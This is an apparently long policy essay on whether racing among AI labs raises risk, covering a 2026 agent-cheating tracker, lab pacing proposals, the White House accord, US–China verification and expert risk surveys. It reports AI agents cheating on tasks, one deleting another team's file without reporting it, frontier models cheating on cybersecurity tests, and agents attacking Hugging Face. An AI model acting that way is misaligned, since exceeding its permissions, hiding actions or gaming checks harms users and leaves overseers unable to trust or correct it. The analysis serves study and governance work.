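Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, found that the leading labs' models tended to be among the more trustworthy. We might expect the reverse if racing made labs careless about everything. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

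| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most. The cheating tracker is partly meant to help businesses decide which models they can safely use. Customers' demand for reliability may push labs to reduce cheating even while they race.

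The results can't show whether competition makes labs more or less careful, because there is no lab without rivals to compare them with. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8% even though they all came from one company facing the same competitors, so differences between the models, such as their age, size and training, must explain much of that range. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute also suggest that training matters. Every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and the institute concluded that training techniques substantially shaped how models cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

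The ranking also doesn't measure how careful each company is overall. Customers notice when a model cheats on ordinary tasks, but the tracker doesn't cover whether a lab monitors its internal tests or how long it waits before using a new model itself. OpenAI made the model that cheated least, only four months after it went a week without noticing that its agents were attacking another company.

### How to find out whether competition is the cause

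A better experiment would vary the competition. Some people would develop the technology alone, some would have a rival but gain nothing extra by finishing first, and some would compete for a large prize. If the first two groups were equally cautious and the third took many more risks, the prize would probably be the cause. Another version could make a setback hurt people outside the race, as an AI accident might.

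For real labs, the most useful record would be the planned and actual dates of every safety test and release. Researchers could then check whether labs shorten testing when a rival unexpectedly releases a strong model. Suppose a lab schedules 30 days of testing for each of two similar models. If it cuts testing to 15 days for the model due just after a rival's surprise release but completes all 30 days for the other, competition is a likely reason. One such case could be a coincidence, but the same pattern across many releases and several labs would be hard to explain any other way. The records would also have to note what each test covered, so that researchers don't mistake a faster test for a less thorough one.

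Investigations of accidents could also help. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by AI agents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its proposal focuses on what drove the AI to misbehave and how training produced those motives. Investigators would also need to ask who set the deadlines, which checks staff wanted but didn't get, and whether managers mentioned a rival when they refused. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information. METR could therefore ask employees why Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them.

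## What attempts to slow the race show

Attempts to slow down also test whether competition drives the labs. A lab that hurries only because of its rivals should find it hard to slow down alone, but should welcome a limit that binds everyone. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that progress was too fast or soon would be, but their companies kept releasing stronger models.

Competition would explain this, but so would the profit motive or insincerity. A company that cares mostly about profit would resist even a limit on the whole industry, because the limit would delay its income. A company whose leaders didn't mean what they said would praise limits in general but object to each specific one. How labs respond to proposals that would hurt their business therefore matters more than their warnings.

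### The proposals of 2026

| Date | Who made it | Proposal | Who would slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | A globally coordinated way to pause development | Every lab, once the mechanism exists |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | US support for building tools to slow AI | Nobody yet |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Slower growth in capability, in three steps | Labs in democracies, and eventually labs everywhere |
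| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | American developers, if the bill became law |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Safety controls and audits | Nobody |
| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Any lab that reaches a limit without adequate safeguards |

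Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call for a coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code.

The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for slowing AI. It didn't ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

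The signatories were a small share of the workforce. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. In a copy of the list from the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some of those 267 may have worried about their careers, which would make their signatures more credible, but nobody can check who they are.

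The statement was also vague enough for people with very different views to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's models breaking out of test environments or future ones replacing humanity. The signatures show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that they would accept any particular slowdown.

### Why the labs kept going

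Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

He also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so extra time would have achieved little. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers an objection based on the formal models, in which delay helps only if safety researchers can use the time.

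Under Dario Amodei's plan, each lab first gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Labs in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, called this the first time a lab had promised such measures without waiting for others, but described the measures as modest. Evaluators don't slow a lab down, though they could help enforce a later agreement on speed.

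AI development did not visibly slow that autumn, when Anthropic and Google both released stronger models, but nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the calls for restraint.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown shortly before the share sale might have cost the company billions of dollars even if no rival had taken advantage of it. So we can't tell from Anthropic's behaviour that autumn whether competition or profit was the stronger motive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January Amodei had himself given money as a reason restraint is so hard, calling AI "such a glittering prize".

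OpenAI's record is mixed too. Altman said in September that the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Simple insincerity explains the record less well. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the July attack, and Amodei asked for laws that would let the government block his own company's models. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the statement, denies that it was a bid for favourable regulation or publicity, and says that everyone he knows who signed it was sincere. That is believable of employees, but their sincerity is weaker evidence of what their companies will do.

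Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break it, whatever their reasons. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the labs to set up a joint pacing framework immediately. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support because of the legal difficulties. Even labs that want a common limit and trust each other to keep to it may therefore need the government's help to agree to one.

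Governments can slow labs. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration did this with few published rules. It held back finished models, which doesn't stop a lab from using them to build the next ones.

### The White House accord

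The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came closest to a common rule. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, together with Elon Musk for xAI and Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
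2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

These layers address real failures, since OpenAI had not monitored all its tests before the July attack. But the accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts it wouldn't slow the race. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

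The leading American labs could have used the occasion to propose a shared limit on the pace of AI development, and none would have had to fear slowing down alone. They agreed only on controls, which is some evidence that rivalry among American labs isn't the only obstacle. Trump wanted the industry to press ahead, no Chinese lab was present, and Nvidia, one of the signatories, makes its money by selling chips to the others.

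### How to measure a limit

In OpenAI's November proposal, Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Their suggested yardstick, from Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. If the words that actually follow get a probability of 1/10 on average (a geometric mean), the perplexity is 10. A better model might give them 1/8, which lowers the perplexity to 8. Researchers can measure perplexity with little compute on text that the model hasn't seen.

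Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, because flawed reinforcement learning tasks can teach models to cheat.

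An older result supports Kaplan's first point. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even small models of the time beat people at guessing the next word. Those models couldn't do an office job, so beating humans on this measure is weak evidence of greater general ability.

An insincere lab would also criticise a rival's measure, but Kaplan's objections are sound, and he disclosed figures he could have kept secret. If the two companies agree on a better measure within a few months, that will be good evidence that they want a limit.

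### Bills and the president's opposition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would have the most direct effect. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its central idea resembles that of an October 2025 open letter, which called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people signed the letter. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover existing systems.

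Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei now wants something close to this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements of a good law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing. He still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. If a bill on self-improving AI comes to a vote, the labs' lobbying will test their motives much better than anything they did in 2026, because the bill would bind their American rivals too.

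Such a bill would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Labs that say they are waiting for the government can expect to wait for some time, so they give up little by taking this position, even if they are sincere.

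### The argument for staying ahead

In January 2026, eight months before he called for pacing, Amodei published the best-known case against slowing down, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those states to give up something so valuable, or to enforce a promise if they made one. He concluded that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Semafor summarised it, with export controls on chips holding China back.

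In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Dario Amodei predicted that the race between companies would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", and said the only solution was legislation. Critics thought this didn't go nearly far enough. thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* describes Anthropic as committed to racing to superintelligence.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and let other countries join if they accept common standards. He also thinks a careful company does more good by leading, because rivals copy the leader's safety practices to attract staff and customers, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

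The comparison with swordsmen has little to do with the present gap, which is three to nine months on most estimates. That lead is also too short for the caution Amodei wants. If the United States waited while China kept working, even a nine-month lead would be gone after nine months, and he hopes for an extra year or two. His plan needs a longer lead, Chinese restraint, or a slowdown that shortens the lead less than expected.

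The third possibility deserves more attention, because followers get part of their progress by copying. In the earlier example, the leader works at twice the old pace and stays three months ahead of a follower that copies a quarter of the gap every month. If the leader slows to one and a half times the old pace, it makes six months' less progress over the next year, but its lead shrinks by only about a month and a half. The lead would disappear only if the leader slowed to the speed of the follower's own research. The numbers are invented, but a country that relies heavily on distillation can't continue at full speed when there is less to distil.

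### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for staying ahead undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, as advocates of racing believe, then racing also invites a preventive attack, loss of control and a concentration of power at home, which makes it likely to destroy what the racers hope to protect.

They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint to winning but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each side, winning alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back alone 0. A side then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If winning alone were worth 5 instead, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would do better by racing whatever the other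 did.

The size of the danger largely determines which game the two sides are playing. If winning safely is worth 5, joint restraint is worth 4 and losing control is worth nothing, then winning is worth less on average than joint restraint once the risk of losing control exceeds 20%. Someone who puts that risk at 1% will therefore reject the argument for restraint without making a logical error.

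Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation could bring most of AI's benefits at much lower risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win and that it might not be the United States. This shows that an American government should be willing to give up a good deal to find out whether China would keep an agreement, though it doesn't show that China would.

### Whether limits protect the leaders

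Opponents also say that limits would protect the companies already in front, which is a fair objection to expensive tests and licences. Tests that cost $100 million per model would take about half a day of Anthropic's revenue but could use up everything a start-up had raised. Amodei's June proposal partly avoids this problem by applying only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

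A limit on capability, by contrast, stops the leader first, and companies further back can catch up until they reach the same limit. Such a rule would reduce the leaders' advantage, unless it also made it harder for others to buy chips or publish their models. The kind of rule each lab supports is therefore relevant evidence for people who suspect the labs of seeking protection.

### What an agreement with China would have to verify

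The word "pacing" covers several different promises. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction may develop AI above a specified capability. Amodei means that labs keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. The first promise is easier to put in a treaty, but inspectors would still have to check several things:

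| What inspectors would need to know | How they might find out | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use | Smuggled chips at small sites |
| What the chips are doing | Records kept by the chips, repeats of parts of a training run | Research disguised as ordinary customer use |
| What the models can do | Tests by evaluators inside the labs | A model that the lab never declares |
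| Whether methods have improved | Interviews and access to staff | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |

Yonadav Shavit worked out a method for the first two in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to confirm that it produced those snapshots. Inspectors would also track chip sales, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

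The $3 billion of servers that may have reached China through Malaysia gives an idea of how much hardware could escape controls. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 75,000 chips. They would use around 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 American homes. A site that size would be hard to hide from someone who knew where to look, but many factories use as much electricity, so its power use alone would not identify it.

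Hidden sites become more dangerous as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a site with a tenth of the compute needed today would have enough in a little over three years. The limits would therefore have to become stricter over time.

Neither government would readily let the other's inspectors into its best labs, because they could learn the secrets that spies seek. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help to monitor arms agreements. AI monitoring might reveal less than human inspectors would, but both sides would have to trust the same system.

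The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how much arms control depends on verification. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. All three kept to the ban, even though France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty did not end the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground.

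The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

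Large training runs are hard to hide, like atmospheric nuclear tests, because they need huge buildings and power supplies. Research into better methods can look like ordinary science from outside, as biological weapons work can. An agreement to limit large data centres therefore has a much better chance of holding than a ban on all research towards superintelligence, but researchers could keep finding ways to do more with the chips they were allowed.

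### Talks between the two governments and AI 2040

The United States and China discussed AI in 2026, but the known talks did not produce a limit on how fast it is developed. In July the two sides argued about distillation. During a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay on pacing. A hotline could stop an accident like OpenAI's from looking like an attack by a foreign government. But Washington and Moscow did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years after they opened their hotline, and Amodei worries about what AI might do within a year.

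Amodei also wants to keep the export controls while seeking China's cooperation. The controls give the United States something to trade, but they also give China reason to suspect that an agreement is another way to hold it back. American officials may have to decide whether to relax the controls in return for inspections.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an ambitious international effort to pace AI. The group then tentatively proposed US rules that could start without waiting for a treaty. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China, with other countries joining later.

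Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, also estimated how likely the world is to follow each of several plans. Thezvi reports that after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic that governments and labs would choose well, though he stressed that his numbers were guesses. The statement made some optimism reasonable, since so many insiders had never asked for this before. But he updated his estimates in July, before the White House accord left out any limit on speed and before Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation.

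## What experts estimate and how to combine the parts

Many people besides Kokotajlo have made numerical estimates of how AI might turn out. Few of these estimates measure the danger of racing itself, and they cover such different events that they are easy to misuse.

### A panel that rated competition as a risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey that came closest to asking experts about the race. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

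One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush AI out to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It was among the four risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
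| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The study defines a catastrophe broadly, so these percentages are not the chance of a civilisation-level disaster. Its definition includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. For comparison, $100 billion is less than half of what four American companies invested in a single quarter of 2026. Forecasting tournaments mentioned in the study set the bar at 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

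The panel also wasn't a random sample. Some members volunteered, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. When all of them picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, concentration of power came second, with 23.5% choosing it, but competitive dynamics wasn't in the top five.

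The effect of precautions may be the most useful result. The experts' estimates for competition and concentration of power start at similar levels, but precautions lower the first by about ten percentage points and the second by only seven. This suggests that the experts think the harm from racing is easier to prevent. The evidence is weak because the margins of error are wide and each expert could have imagined different precautions.

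### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that also asked about an intelligence explosion. It came before reasoning models and before agents that carry out research tasks, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Each researcher answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

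| Cause in the question | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The Delphi percentages are also averages, so a minority's very high answers may have raised them too.

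The last row shows how much wording matters. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. But its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so the group's answers were inconsistent even though no individual's were. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question.

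Only 15% of the people invited took part in the survey. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because he thought many questions assumed that AI was an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in her *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk. She adds that the median was still 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers produced the result, but it also means that many answers were first impressions.

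A larger survey seems to contradict this one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024, about 4% of those invited. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that questions about probabilities hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

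The two results are compatible, because someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation. The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 3.9% named concentration of power. These three categories are the closest to the outcomes that matter here, and together they were named about as often as malicious use.

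Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee a considered view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety.

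### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer figures, from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

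The experts also estimated a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a disaster for those countries, but it would not amount to domination, because people have overthrown authoritarian governments before.

These are the best recent figures on how the risk depends on AI progress, and their threshold of 10% of humanity is much closer to civilisation-level stakes than the threshold in the Delphi study. But the two scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes as well as how fast, and neither mentions a race. Even the people who ask such questions can be misled by the wording. The institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its report on an earlier round, which had misdescribed what the answers to one question meant.

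### Personal estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presented his figure alongside those of other well-known people. The last two rows come from *Why do Experts Disagree*.

| Person | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
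|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | Human extinction | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Human extinction | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | 99% |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Existential catastrophe | Effectively zero |

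These estimates show that some of the people who know the technology best take the danger seriously, including people who profit from it. They don't establish that the risk is 10% or 20%, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Averaging them would make no sense, since they cover different events and periods. Axios points out that a researcher who says 10% may just mean that the outcome is very uncertain. None of the estimates measures how much of the danger comes from racing.

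The reasons behind an estimate are more useful than the number itself because other people can check them. Hubinger's reason was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He also called the risk from existing models low (Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). So his estimate depends on how soon superintelligence arrives and whether anyone finds a plan first. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave no number when he joined its board that month. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that warning is nearly as informative as a percentage.

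### Building an estimate

A reader can instead build an estimate from the separate parts of the claim. They first choose an outcome and a date, and list the steps that would have to happen. They then give each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Four steps at 50% each give about 6%, and four at 80% give about 41%, so people who disagree only moderately about each step can reach very different estimates.

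The following table combines the parts for loss of control, domination and a war between great powers by 2050. All the inputs are invented. The sceptic expects AI to improve more slowly and institutions to cope, while the worried person expects neither.

| Outcome | Steps | Sceptical case | Worried case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI becomes powerful enough; humans lose control of it; they never regain it | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5% | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32% |
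| Domination | AI becomes powerful enough; humans keep control of it; one group's lead lasts; the group turns it into permanent rule | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5% | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% |
| War | A nuclear-armed state fears a rival's AI; fighting breaks out over it; the fighting becomes nuclear | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2% | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% |

To combine the outcomes, we have to allow for overlap. In this example, domination requires humans to keep control of the AI, so it can't happen together with loss of control, and we can add the two probabilities. That gives 2% in the sceptical case and 42% in the worried one. War, however, might break out in a world that was already heading for one of the other outcomes. The worried total would stay at 42% if that were always the case and rise to 48% if it never were. The sceptical total is about 2% either way.

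Changing one input at a time shows which disagreements matter most. If the sceptic accepts the worried person's 50% chance that humans lose control of powerful AI, the sceptic's total rises from about 2% to 8%. Accepting the worried person's view of how long leads last raises it only to 3%. With these inputs, the two should argue mostly about whether developers can control powerful AI, even though public debate about the race is mostly about who is ahead.

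### How much of the risk the race adds

The figures above are total risks. The risk that racing adds is the total with a race minus the total without one, and it matters more for deciding whether to slow the race.

The total risk can be high even if racing adds little to it. If controlling superintelligence is so hard that developers would fail 40% of the time in a race and 38% without one, racing adds only two percentage points. If control is instead easy for anyone who takes care, the risk might be 5% with a race and 0.5% without one. The total risk is then an eighth as large, but racing adds 4.5 points, so ending the race would reduce the risk by more than twice as much as in the first case.

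The answer also depends on what replaces the race. In the next table, the worried person thinks that without a race, the chance of losing control of powerful AI would fall from 50% to 30%, and the chance that a nuclear-armed state fears a rival's AI from 50% to 20%. If several developers agree on limits, the chance that one group's lead lasts also falls from 50% to 20%. If the race ends because one developer has no rivals left, that chance rises to 70%. The totals assume that war doesn't overlap with the other outcomes.

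| Outcome | Race | Several developers agree on limits | One developer without rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 32% | 19% | 19% |
| Domination | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| War | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 48% | 27% | 41% |

The race adds 21 points compared with an agreement, but only seven compared with a monopoly, because a monopoly's higher risk of domination cancels most of its gain in safety. Anyone who estimates how much danger the race adds should therefore say what they are comparing it with.

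No survey has measured this difference. The Delphi figure for competitive dynamics comes closest in its wording, but experts may have included catastrophes that would have happened without competition. Gan's model compares a race with a common rule, but he borrowed or assumed its main inputs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of how much racing adds to the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If the Institute's slow and rapid scenarios are the only possibilities, and racing raises the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 60%, the risk rises by 2.4 percentage points, from 4.4% to 6.8%. This assumes that racing affects the risk only by making rapid progress more likely. If racing also makes developers less careful at any given speed, it adds more risk.

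### Common mistakes

Multiplying gives the wrong answer if the steps share a cause and the estimates ignore it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, and each of four steps has a 90% chance if one happens and a 10% chance if not. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four gives 6%. But all four steps happen in about 66% of cases with an explosion and almost none without one, so the true figure is about 33%. Each probability must therefore assume that the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the chance of the second step rises from 50% to 82% if the first has happened.

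Splitting almost any claim into enough steps can also make it look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. A simple check is to split the opposite claim the same way. "AI will not cause a catastrophe" can be split into ten things that must go right, which at 80% each also give 11%. One of the two claims must be true, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, and at least one of the lists must be wrong. Usually the list includes unnecessary steps or leaves out other routes to the same result. For example, a company that controlled the army could gain power without winning over the media.

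Vivid stories cause the opposite mistake by making domination seem more likely than it is. Each detail in Tegmark's tale of the Omega Team makes the tale seem more believable, but also makes it less likely, because one more thing has to happen. The 2023 survey may show the same effect, since researchers gave a higher probability when the question named a specific cause.

Finally, the lack of an AI catastrophe so far does not prove that AI is safe, although some people argue that it does. If the risk were 5% a year, there would still be a 60% chance of getting through ten years unharmed, so a quiet decade can't rule out a risk of that size. Past AI was also much weaker than the systems that people worry about. The record does count against a high risk from the models already in use, which fits Hubinger's view of them. Near misses, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026,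 are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe because they show which safeguards fail.

Waiting for a disaster to settle the question has its own risks. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma."
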